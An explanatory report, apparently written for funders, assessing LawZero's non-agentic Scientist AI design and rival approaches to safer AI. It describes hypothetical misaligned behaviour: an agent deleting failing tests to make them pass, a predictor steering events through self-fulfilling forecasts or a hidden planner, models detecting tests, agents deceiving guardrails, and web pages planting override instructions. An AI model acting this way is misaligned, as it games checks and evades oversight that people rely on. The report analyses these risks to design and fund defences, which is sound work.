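In the design that Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe in *The Scientist AI*, a program sorts the raw data into two kinds of record before any training. They call this contextualisation. The program records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts. It records nearly everything else as a claim that somebody made, with the source, place and date. Their example is the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. He was wrong, but the data can safely include a record of what he wrote because it is true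 that he wrote it.

They also imagine somebody flooding the internet with text that says the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make the problem harder to fix. The Predictor would receive many true records of what flat-Earthers write. It could learn a lot about flat-Earthers from these records without raising its estimate of the probability that the Earth is flat.

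Sorting alone would only produce a good predictor of what people say, so Bengio and colleagues add a training rule. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, and the Predictor must give that statement a probability. They expect the truth of a claim to be useful because one fact can explain many records. If a compound dissolves in water, that fact helps explain why textbooks, suppliers and laboratory notes in several languages all report that it does, whereas without it each record would need its own explanation.

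This is plausible for chemistry, where people can test a claim and tend to notice when it is wrong. It is less certain for a popular myth, since thousands of identical claims could also have a short explanation if everybody copied the same book. The Predictor could distinguish a true claim from a copied myth only if its data included measurements that bear on the myth, or evidence of who copied whom. Bengio and colleagues treat the point as an assumption that still needs testing. They suggest asking the system about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and checking whether the answers differ as they should.

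### No reward for consequences

Bengio and colleagues forbid any link between the Predictor's training and the effects of its answers, which rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the Predictor's numbers to fit a fixed set of data. Developers also may not release several versions to the public and keep the one with the best results, because that would select a version based on the effects of its answers. If they observe what a forecast led to, they may add the observation to the data for a later training run, where it is treated like any other record.

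The Predictor's designers make sure that no event after an answer can count for or against it in training, because people read the answers and may act on them in ways that change events. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the World Cup will end. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. He is tempted to do this only because he is rewarded for accuracy and can also affect the result.

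The Predictor must still be able to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast worries customers, and the chance of failure rises by 0.6 percentage points for every point in the forecast. If the system publishes 10 per cent, the true chance becomes 16 per cent and the forecast is wrong. The system needs a number *q* that is still correct after people have read it:

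*q* = 0.10 + 0.6*q*, so *q* = 0.25

Sometimes more than one forecast passes this test. Customers might ignore any forecast below 20 per cent, leaving the bank with a 5 per cent risk of failure, but panic at anything higher, raising the risk to 90 per cent. A forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would then prove accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, yet the choice may determine whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, a separate program that passes questions to the Predictor and decides which answers to release. The design still involves a choice about the future, but it follows rules that people write and audit in readable code, such as a rule to prefer the forecast that does less harm.

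### One question from start to finish

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a new drug works against a lung disease. The numbers here are only illustrations.

1. The data contain a press release in which the manufacturer praises the drug, and measurements from a trial. The sorting program records the press release as something the manufacturer said and the measurements as facts.
2. Few new drugs work, so before seeing this evidence the Predictor gives "the drug works" a probability of 20 per cent. The manufacturer would have praised the drug with a probability of 95 per cent if it worked and 80 per cent if it did not. The press release therefore raises the estimate only to 23 per cent. The trial results are six times as likely if the drug works, and they raise it to 64 per cent.
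3. The Explainer suggests that it matters whether the patients knew who was getting the real drug. The Predictor gives an 80 per cent chance that they did not know, in which case the drug works with a probability of 72 per cent. If they did know, the probability is 32 per cent. The weighted average is again 64 per cent, and the doctor can now see which assumption to check.
4. Before releasing the answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a serious injury is if the doctor sees the answer and how likely it is if the doctor does not. The chance rises from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. This is below the limit that the operators have set, so the scaffold releases the answer.
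5. The doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug.

In the fourth step, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, a separate check that can block an output. It compares the two risks by their log-odds. If the chance of harm is *p*₁ with the answer and *p*₀ without it, the increase is

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

and the scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a fixed limit. For the doctor's question it is about 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, the answer goes through.

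In LawZero's example of a question that should fail this test, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the steps a 55 per cent chance of working and estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would cause serious harm, so the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction". If the chance of harm were 5 per cent without the answer, the increase in log-odds would be 2.1, far above the limit of 0.5.

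Log-odds are useful here because they register changes in very small risks. If an answer raised the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, slightly more than in the toxin case. The probability itself would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which an operator could easily overlook.

The same calculation can check an agent's actions. The agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates how much it would increase the risk of harm, and the scaffold blocks or allows it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system may be agentic even though the Predictor is not.

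### How much of Scientist AI exists

So far Scientist AI is mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting program must do but do not give a finished algorithm. They argue that developers could build the Predictor with the same data, computing and kinds of network as today's language models without losing any predictive power, but they have not tested this. Their argument for its accuracy is about what happens as data and computing grow without limit, and they leave most of the experiments to future work.

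Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component of the Predictor at increasing scales and that much remains to be done. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and test the core components at scale. None of these publications reports results from a complete Predictor.

LawZero's first product will probably be more modest. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. A LawZero employee told the newspaper that a completely new model might come "at the end". The 2025 paper had already set out this order, with a guardrail made by further training an existing frontier model in the short term and a system trained from scratch later. The group wants to pursue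 both at once so that it has something to offer whenever dangerous agents appear.

A grant for the guardrail and a grant for the full Predictor would fund quite different work. The July 2026 design rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. A guardrail built on one could be ready much sooner, but it would start with the tendencies that Scientist AI is meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments with an adapted language model could help show whether their training method makes a system safer and more accurate. The guardrail might therefore provide some evidence about the larger project, but it would not prove that anyone can build it.

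### Confined oracles

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how people could control and use a very intelligent oracle, whatever its goals or training. Safety would come largely from restrictions such as cutting it off from other computers or resetting it after each question. Bengio and colleagues contrast this attempt to contain a finished superintelligence with their own plan, which is to control the training so that the system is unlikely to develop preferences.

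Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed a way to train an oracle so that it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and its makers score it against what actually happens. The rest of the time, people read the answer but nobody scores it. The oracle's score therefore depends only on cases in which its answer could not have changed anything. Fornasiere and colleagues draw on this idea for Scientist AI. They would ask the estimator how likely an event would be if the estimator gave a particular answer, regardless of the answer it would actually give.

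The scoring scheme works for questions that events will settle, such as next month's price of wheat. It doesn't help determine whether a new theory of consciousness is correct, because no later event will reveal the answer. It also leaves most of the oracle's answers unusable for training, since if the machine hides one answer in a hundred, its makers can learn from only that one.

A chatbot with no tools or internet access is already an oracle in the loose sense, because it only produces text and leaves any action to its user. But companies train chatbots partly on human approval, the kind of reward that Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted to avoid. No leading developer is known to have trained a frontier model with their proposed scoring scheme.

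### Bounded services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler doubts that very capable AI has to be a single mind. He describes a large collection of services, each of which delivers a particular result with limited time and resources. If engineers were designing an aircraft, one service might propose wing shapes, another might simulate the airflow, and a third might estimate the cost, while the engineers compared the results and chose. Developers would train each service only for its own task. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any single system improving itself.

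The limits apply to the task and do not always keep a person in charge of the action. A translation service returns a text for somebody to use, but a delivery robot, which is also a service, acts directly. Drexler's proposal therefore includes some narrow agents, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also allows for them. A system that can only drive a car might be safe enough to operate because it knows so little about anything else, although Bengio's group warns that several narrow systems could still collude.

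Companies have sold many separate AI services, such as translation and speech recognition, for years. Drexler's complete collection of services, which could do everything a general agent could, exists only in his report. The market has partly moved away from this design, since one large language model now does many jobs that he assigned to different services. A funder who liked his idea would probably pay for the software it still lacks, which would divide a large project among many limited systems and keep each within its limits, rather than for another translation program.

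### Predicting researchers who do not exist

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could get useful work out of such a model without turning it into an agent. Developers would train the model only to predict what it would observe, such as the next words of a document. A user might then write the title page of a paper in which a brilliant team, after years of work, explains how to make advanced AI safe, and the model would predict the rest. Researchers would read the result and decide whether to believe it.

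A conditioned predictor relies on imitating people, which contextualisation is meant to remove. It predicts what somebody would write, including their mistakes, whereas Scientist AI estimates whether a statement is true. Users also have to describe the imaginary text and its author carefully. If they date the text far in the future, the most likely author may be another AI, and the model would then predict what that AI would write.

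The two designs are similar enough that one could imitate the other. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could get ordinary text prediction from Scientist AI by asking it for the probability of every possible next word. Fornasiere and colleagues would block much of this in a public version. Users could not ask how an agent would behave, because questions like "what would an expert chemist do in my position?" are an easy way to get dangerous instructions.

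The predictors have existed for years, because pretraining produces one every time a company builds a large language model. The research method is still mainly an idea described in a paper. A user can already invent a title page and ask a model to write the rest, but nobody has shown that this can produce years of reliable new research rather than text that looks like it.

### Outputs with a proof

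David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, with Bengio among them, set a stricter condition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the relevant part of the world behaves, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether a proposed output meets the specification. An AI may find the output by any method, but nobody uses it unless it comes with a proof, for example that

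P(harm | output) ≤ δ in every situation that the world model allows

where δ is the highest risk that the operators accept.

For an insulin pump, for example, the world model contains equations for how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. The AI writes a program that sets the doses, along with a proof that the program meets the specification for every combination of meals in the model. A much simpler program then checks the proof line by line. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust or even understand the AI that found it.

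The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If the equations leave out exercise, the patient may collapse after a run even if the proof is perfect. The pump also acts by itself once the doctor has switched it on. So a proof-checked system can be an agent, but somebody has checked its possible actions in advance.

Fornasiere and colleagues use a similar division of labour in Scientist AI, where a generator that nobody needs to trust suggests ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. The estimator gives a probability, which can be wrong in ways that a checked proof cannot, but the estimator can also handle questions that nobody knows how to write as equations, such as whether a message will frighten its reader.

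Engineers have proved useful properties of small programs and simple controllers for decades. They can do this because the relevant part of the world is small and they know how it works. Proving such properties of a general AI system would require a mathematical model of a whole economy or a human society, and this kind of proof exists only as a framework on paper.

### Narrow scientific models

Narrow scientific models are the least speculative alternative because people already use them. The best known is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained on protein structures that laboratories had measured. A biologist enters a protein's amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. The biologist then decides what to test.

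A model for one field can still help choose experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a method based on information gain, which is how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment gains nothing if both predict the same result, but it gains one bit, the most possible in this case, if they predict opposite results, because the result will show which theory is correct.

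Simulating every possible experiment would take too long, so Bengio's group would train a network to estimate the gain. The system repeatedly picks an experiment, draws one of its theories at random according to their weights, and generates the result that theory predicts. After training on many such cases, the network can estimate a new experiment's gain directly, and a second network learns to propose experiments with high estimates. Scientists run the experiments they approve and add the results to the data. The group argues that much of science therefore needs no agent, and that models with knowledge of a single field may be enough for most of it.

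They also suggest making narrow models from a general one. Developers would use the large non-agentic system to generate training examples for one field, then train a smaller model on them. The smaller model would have some of the general system's skill without its knowledge of other subjects. Nobody can do this with Scientist AI until a general version exists.

Narrow models are more reliable than general ones but can do fewer kinds of tasks. For example, AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape but cannot judge whether an agent's next command will damage a hospital's computers.

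### The designs side by side

| Design | Output | Who acts | Most advanced version by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI, full system | The probability that a statement is true, with reasons | The person who asked | A mathematical design; LawZero is testing components and has reported no complete system |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail on an existing model | An estimate of harm that decides whether to block an action | The agent, if the guardrail lets the action through | In development at LawZero |
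| Confined oracle | An answer to a question | The reader | Chatbots without tools come closest; training on hidden answers exists only on paper |
| Bounded services | One specified product, such as a translation or a design | The customer, another service or, for some tasks, the service itself | Many separate commercial services; the complete collection exists only in Drexler's report |
| Conditioned predictor | The text that an imagined researcher would write | The reader | Pretrained language models; reliable new research by this method exists only on paper |
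| Proof-checked system | A plan or program with a proof that it meets a specification | A person or the approved program | Proofs for small programs and simple controllers; the general version exists only on paper |
| Narrow scientific model | A prediction in one field, such as the shape of a protein | The scientist | In routine use |

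## Are the alternatives safer, and do they stay non-agentic?

A foundation that funds a non-agentic design is trying to make AI safer. If the finished system is no safer than an agent, the money is wasted, and the system could do harm if people trust it. Yudkowsky raised this worry in 2012 about a design that was only a few lines of hypothetical code.

### Can a tool have hidden goals?

In his exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched how a far more powerful Google Maps might work. In outline:

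```
goal = work out what the user wants from the request
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict what the action would lead to, given the data
    score = rate the outcome against the goal
    keep the action if its score is the highest so far
report the best action and its likely consequences
```

Only the last line makes the program a tool rather than an agent.

Yudkowsky replied that Karnofsky had left out all the difficult parts: how the program would understand the user, model the world, search for a plan and explain the result. He called these four parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they worked.

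The search is harder than it looks in the loop, because no computer can go through every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Anybody can check a solution by making the moves, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Its answers would then depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

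Explaining the result is no easier. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move would have listed billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, its users might be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted, so they would probably ask for plans that people can understand. The program would then need a way to choose between explanations, and Yudkowsky used an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, to show how that could go wrong.

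A patient asks a program how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers that the patient will die soon whatever happens, and that this forecast is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

Other ways of scoring the answer also have problems. If the program scores answers by how well things turn out, it may select a falsehood that leads the patient to do something sensible. If it scores them by how happy the patient is, it may select whatever persuades the patient to take drugs. Yudkowsky's point was that a program can steer people even if it only displays text, not that any particular failure was certain.

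Karnofsky's program might not make these mistakes. It scores actions, such as taking a medicine, and reports the best one. The patient is in danger only if the program also scores its own reports by what people do after reading them. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can build a program that explains well without scoring its reports this way. Yudkowsky expected that any design precise enough to check would have a fatal flaw, but in 2012 he had no such design to examine.

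In the Scientist AI papers, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to treat an ambiguous question as uncertain instead of settling on one reading, and they leave any planning to the scaffold. Training would not favour the fatal answer to Bur's patient, because it never scores an answer by the reader's reaction.

A predictor could also develop a goal by accident. Some writers argue that the best predictor across many subjects may be a system that plans towards goals, because planning works in every subject while a special rule works in only one. Others reply that developers make predictors by fitting models to past observations, and that people who fear a scheming predictor have first imagined an agent and then given it the job of predicting.

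Nobody can settle this by asking the model, since its answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Researchers call the problem of getting at what the answers leave out "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say they have solved only part of it. They expect the Predictor to reveal whatever it can put into words, but they admit its network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. It could even contain a hidden planner that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

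### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor with no goals can publish a forecast that comes true because people believe it. Suppose a forecast that a bank run is 99 per cent likely would start the run, while a forecast of 1 per cent would calm the customers. Either forecast would prove accurate.

A common way to score a forecast is to square its error. If the forecast is *p* and the true chance is also *p*, the average penalty is

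*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

This gives 0.0099 for both the 99 per cent and 1 per cent forecasts, so accuracy alone doesn't select the harmless one.

It can even select the harmful one. If the bank is a little weaker, so that the most reassuring accurate forecast is 5 per cent, the penalty for that forecast is 0.0475, nearly five times the penalty for the forecast that causes the run. Because the outcome is easier to predict when there is a run, training that rewarded the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts would push it towards ruining the bank.

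Armstrong and O'Rorke's scheme removes this incentive by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. But the system then learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If the bank's risk is 10 per cent when nobody reads the forecast, the system will forecast 10 per cent, which may be wrong once customers read it.

Bengio and colleagues instead have the Predictor account for the effect of publishing a forecast. Both forecasts are then acceptable, and the scaffold can use its written rules to select 1 per cent.

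Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people have read it. Suppose drivers stay at home if they hear that a traffic jam is at least 50 per cent likely, which cuts the risk to 10 per cent. If they hear any lower number, they all set out, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the number that comes closest to being correct. Here that is 50 per cent, which is wrong by 40 percentage points, so the scaffold would do better to withhold the forecast.

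A trained Predictor might also consistently favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Bengio and colleagues study this with a point that moves one step left or right along a line at each moment. If the published forecast of a move to the right is between 25 and 75 per cent, the point's chance of moving right equals that forecast, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor could steer the point to position +10 by publishing 75 per cent when the point was left of +10 and 25 per cent when it was right of +10, and checking the forecasts' accuracy would not reveal the steering.

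Bengio and colleagues propose a symmetry condition to prevent this. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them should not change the training. A Predictor that satisfies the same condition must treat left and right as mirror images. If it publishes 75 per cent at −5, it has to publish 25 per cent at +5, which pushes the point away from +10. But the condition does not stop it from steering the point to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, and they also call the condition strong and difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

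### What LawZero's theorem proves

The July 2026 argument addresses the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are, on the whole, from the honest ones. Their theorem is

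P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. If *C* were instead a billion, the limit would be 100 per cent, so the theorem would offer no protection. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small.

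The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails to protect 100 users, each of whom has 100 conversational turns that matter for safety. To cause the harm, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

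0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small only because the illustration does. A Predictor might learn one false rule, for example that flattery never hurts anybody, and approve all 10,000 turns because of it. If 1 per cent of Predictors had learned the rule, *R* would be at least 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, more generally, dangerous Predictors may not be rare if training hardly penalises the kind of harmful error they make.

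They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal about what happens after an answer. Training could favour dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does measure, such as how well a Predictor fits the data. This is a good reason to expect less steering than in a system trained by reinforcement learning, but a funder can't use it to estimate *C*.

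Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice, as the paper concedes. Researchers could instead train many Predictors from different random starting points and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but a search that found none might have missed them. A funder could pay for this search before paying for a full system, since it could produce evidence against the project early.

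The theorem also provides little reassurance if an honest Predictor behind the same guardrail would not be safe enough. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so many small risks can add up. Suppose it withholds any answer that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.5 or more, and a user receives 20 answers that each raise them by 0.49. If the increases add, a risk of one in a million becomes a risk of 1.8 per cent, even though every answer passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for a series of answers, but they leave the details to future work.

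Readers who doubt that *C* is small can fall back on a weaker result. With enough computing, the Predictor's answers approach the honest answers, and it inherits whatever safety those answers provide. But developers stop training after a limited time, and this result doesn't cover the imperfect Predictor they would use.

Even if all the conditions hold, the argument covers only a Predictor's own hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, mistakes caused by missing data, several Predictors working together, and agents built on top of a Predictor. It also assumes that nobody has chosen the training data or the starting assumptions to steer the result. LawZero called the argument "not an absolute guarantee", but also announced that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off. That makes sense for hidden goals but not for misuse, because a more accurate predictor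 can also be more useful to someone planning a poisoning.

### What outside critics say

Two independent critics wrote about the 2025 version of Scientist AI. Several of their objections also apply to the conditions of the later argument.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* questions whether a system can learn about causes without acting. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. More records of the same kind may never show which, but a randomized experiment can. The essay concludes that a system that cannot experiment will fall behind those that can.

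A Predictor can still learn from experiments that other people have run. Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies and repeated measurements in the data and to train the system on questions about interventions. A commenter on the essay added that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's author answered that a system that relied on such descriptions would only index existing knowledge. Somebody still has to run the trial for a new drug. Scientist AI may therefore be slower than an agent, but the objection doesn't show that it cannot learn causes.

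The other critic doubted that the designers could define a neutral starting point. Scientist AI gives shorter theories more weight, but a theory's length depends on the language it is written in. A theory that takes one line in physics notation could take a page in another. Bengio and colleagues assume a broad and neutral prior. Plentiful data can correct a poor choice of prior, but there is little data on rare disasters, so the choice could affect the estimates that a guardrail needs.

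The same critic also thought a predictor might pass information to later versions of itself through its effects on the world. Its answers change what people do, people record what happened, and the records become data for the next version. The July design allows this loop but doesn't reward any version for influencing the next one, which makes deliberate steering less likely. However, the theorem covers only a single Predictor trained on fixed data.

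The July paper answers two of the critic's earlier objections. The first was that a system would make worse predictions if it ignored the effects of its own answers. The new Predictor has to forecast those effects. The critic had also asked how anyone would know that training had reached the ideal result. The theorem doesn't require that result because it applies at every stage of training, but it does require *C* to be small throughout.

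### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a predictor that never develops a goal can become part of an agent. Bengio explained how in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026. Anyone with an honest predictor can ask how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal. A short program can then do the following:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
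3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the description of the situation and start again.

This is Karnofsky's loop with the last step changed from reporting an action to taking it, as Tallinn had feared in 2011. Software often takes actions itself already. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds.

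The resulting agent can be dangerous even if every prediction is honest. Suppose a programmer tells it to make all the tests of a piece of software pass, and the predictor gives these illustrative probabilities:

| Action | All tests pass | All tests pass and the software works properly |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the faulty code | 80% | 78% |
| Ask a colleague to repair it | 70% | 69% |
| Delete the failing tests | 99% | 3% |

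A program that uses only the middle column will delete the tests. Bengio's agent would consider a safety goal as well as the user's goal, as in the last column, so it would repair the code.

Someone has to write that safety goal, which requires defining harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. A predictor can work with a less robust definition, because only the guardrail uses it. The agent's loop, however, searches for the action with the highest score, so it will tend to find any loophole in the definition.

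Converting a predictor into an agent takes little programming but may take a lot of computing. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the program queries the predictor about 50 possible actions at each one. That makes 10,000 queries, whereas an agent that picks its actions directly makes 200 choices. If the program looks two steps ahead, it must evaluate 2,500 combinations at every step. A simple converted agent would therefore be slow and expensive to run. The owner could cut the cost by having another model suggest a few good actions, or by training a smaller network to copy the program's choices. Both are far cheaper than training a frontier-scale predictor, which Wiblin says would cost billions of dollars.

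The July safety argument also doesn't cover the system after the conversion. Bengio told Wiblin that he could extend the same kind of mathematics to an agent, and that LawZero intends to design one after the guardrail. LawZero confirmed in July that agentic extensions are part of its current research. A funder who wants to pay only for a system that stays non-agentic would therefore need a grant agreement with LawZero that names the part of the work it covers.

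Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). They want to increase intelligence and limit the other two. The four-step program supplies both a goal and the ability to act without changing the predictor, and a person can supply them too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical case in which somebody asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail might withhold the plan, but only if it recognised the danger.

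Nearly ten years after Karnofsky's essay, Gwern went further, writing that agency increasingly looked like the default in capable models and was difficult to keep out. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which designers sometimes build into a simple system by accident. His main evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text. OpenAI hadn't built it as an agent, but the text it predicted included a lot of writing by people pursuing goals.

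This is good evidence about models that imitate people, and it counts against conditioned predictors in particular. It counts less against Scientist AI, whose designers want to avoid imitation, or AlphaFold, which has learned only about proteins. No general predictor has been trained LawZero's way, so nobody can yet say whether one would behave as Gwern expects.

The difference affects what a funder can do. Keeping the model away from reckless users will not prevent agency that appears by itself. But if somebody has to add the loop, the model's owner can make this harder by keeping the trained model on its own computers, limiting the number of questions and refusing those that ask for the best next action. These measures fail if somebody steals the model or the owner decides to build the agent.

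The risk that someone will turn a predictor into an agent is also a weak reason to fund agent safety instead. A developer who can build a well-behaved agent can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one by changing its goal. A safe agent is therefore as open to this kind of abuse as a predictor, and it can already act.

### Capability spillover

In 2012 one of Karnofsky's readers argued that every advance in tools makes agents easier to build. Scientist AI would provide several things an agent needs, including a model of the world, reliable probabilities and a way to judge plans. Since it could also predict ordinary text, a company might use it to improve its existing products.

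How much of this help would reach agent developers depends on how well the research goes. Bengio told Wiblin that his method might produce more capable systems as well as more honest ones. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the companies would have a strong reason to invest in the method themselves. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. The companies have little to copy if Wiblin is right, but if Bengio is right, they will want the method, and a grant could speed up agents.

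Developers could probably copy the accuracy of a non-agentic system without its safety, which makes copying more harmful than if the two were inseparable. A company could sort its data into facts and claims, train an accurate predictor, and then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an agent. The company would keep much of the benefit but drop the ban on rewarding the model for the consequences of its outputs.

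A funder can reduce spillover through the terms of the grant. Researchers could publish their safety arguments, failed experiments and test results immediately, but hold back the trained model, the sorting program and the training code until outside reviewers had judged how much these would help agent developers. The reviewers could then share the code with developers who agreed to use it only for a guardrail. Holding work back would make it harder to check and slower to spread, so the rule makes most sense for results that would help every agent, and least for a test that only finds faults. It also comes too late for ideas that are already public, such as the July design.

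### Misuse

A predictor without goals will answer a criminal as readily as a doctor unless somebody prevents it. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse from their theorem and rely on the guardrail to withhold dangerous answers. Bengio told Wiblin that a person who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or simply tell the system to look after itself.

The owner can prevent the first of these by offering answers through a controlled service and never releasing the trained model. Users may also try to split a dangerous question into harmless parts. The guardrail in the July design can consider earlier questions, but this helps only if the owner knows which questions came from the same person. Dangerous subjects would therefore require identity checks and records shared across accounts.

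Contextualisation gives some protection against hidden instructions. If a web page contains an instruction to ignore the system's rules, the sorting program records that somebody wrote those words, and nothing in the design makes the Predictor obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help against poisoned data too, but they do not claim it would stop an attack on the sorting program itself.

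A serious drawback of strict access rules is that they leave a powerful system in the hands of whoever runs the service. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is more likely than an accidental loss of control over AI, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent that loss. He wants a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. A funder cannot arrange such an agreement through a research grant, but it can require that several independent bodies decide together who gets access.

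### False reassurance

A guardrail can increase total risk if its users take more chances because of it. Suppose a company uses one that blocks 90 per cent of an agent's harmful actions. If the company then feels safe enough to give the agent 20 times as much dangerous work, twice as many harmful actions will get through as before.

The first product LawZero plans to offer is a guardrail made by adapting a language model, and the July theorem doesn't apply to a Predictor that starts as a language model. People could easily expect too much of this product. Iulian Serban, who directs LawZero's research and development, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems", and a buyer who had read only the announcement might think that a mathematical proof covered the guardrail.

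Good test results can mislead as well. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected tests and changed their behaviour. The second critic of the 2025 proposal warned that an agent smarter than the guardrail could deceive it about an action's purpose. Wiblin expects companies to automate AI research, let an AI monitor the work, and feel reassured when it reports nothing wrong.

Clear publication rules would help here, and they have fewer drawbacks than secrecy. A funder can require the developer to state on the product which system the theorem covers, which harms it leaves out and which assumptions are untested. It can also require the developer to publish how many harmful actions the guardrail missed when outside testers had an agent try to deceive it. Companies that want the guardrail could be required to agree not to give their agents more freedom until those testers have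 checked the agent and the guardrail together.

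## How could an alternative reduce risk if agents exist anyway?

Even if a non-agentic system were as safe as its designers hope, less safe agents would still exist. To reduce the risk from them, the system would have to change something about those agents, such as how many people use them, which of their actions are blocked, or how their developers build the next ones. It could do this in five ways, which have very different requirements for the system.

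| Route | How capable the alternative must be | When it must be ready | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing agents in some uses | As good as an agent at one job, counting the time of the person who acts on its output | Before buyers reorganise their work around agents | Customers |
| Guardrail | Good enough at predicting harm to judge a particular agent | When that agent starts to act, including in tests | The company that runs the agent |
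| Help with safety research | Better or more trustworthy than the agents that already do such research | Before developers rely on agents to make their successors safe | Safety researchers, then developers |
| Core of a safer agent | About as capable as the best rival agents | Before ordinary agents can cause a catastrophe | A leading developer or a group of governments |
| Cheaper restraint | Able to supply benefits that people would otherwise want agents for | Before governments decide whether to restrict agents | Governments |

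### Replacing agents in some uses

Suppose a hospital wants fewer missed appointments. It could buy an agent that contacts patients and moves bookings by itself, or a program that predicts which patients will miss their appointments so that receptionists can call them. If the program does this job well enough, the hospital has no reason to buy the agent, even if the program can't match it at anything else. There is then one fewer agent that can send messages and change records.

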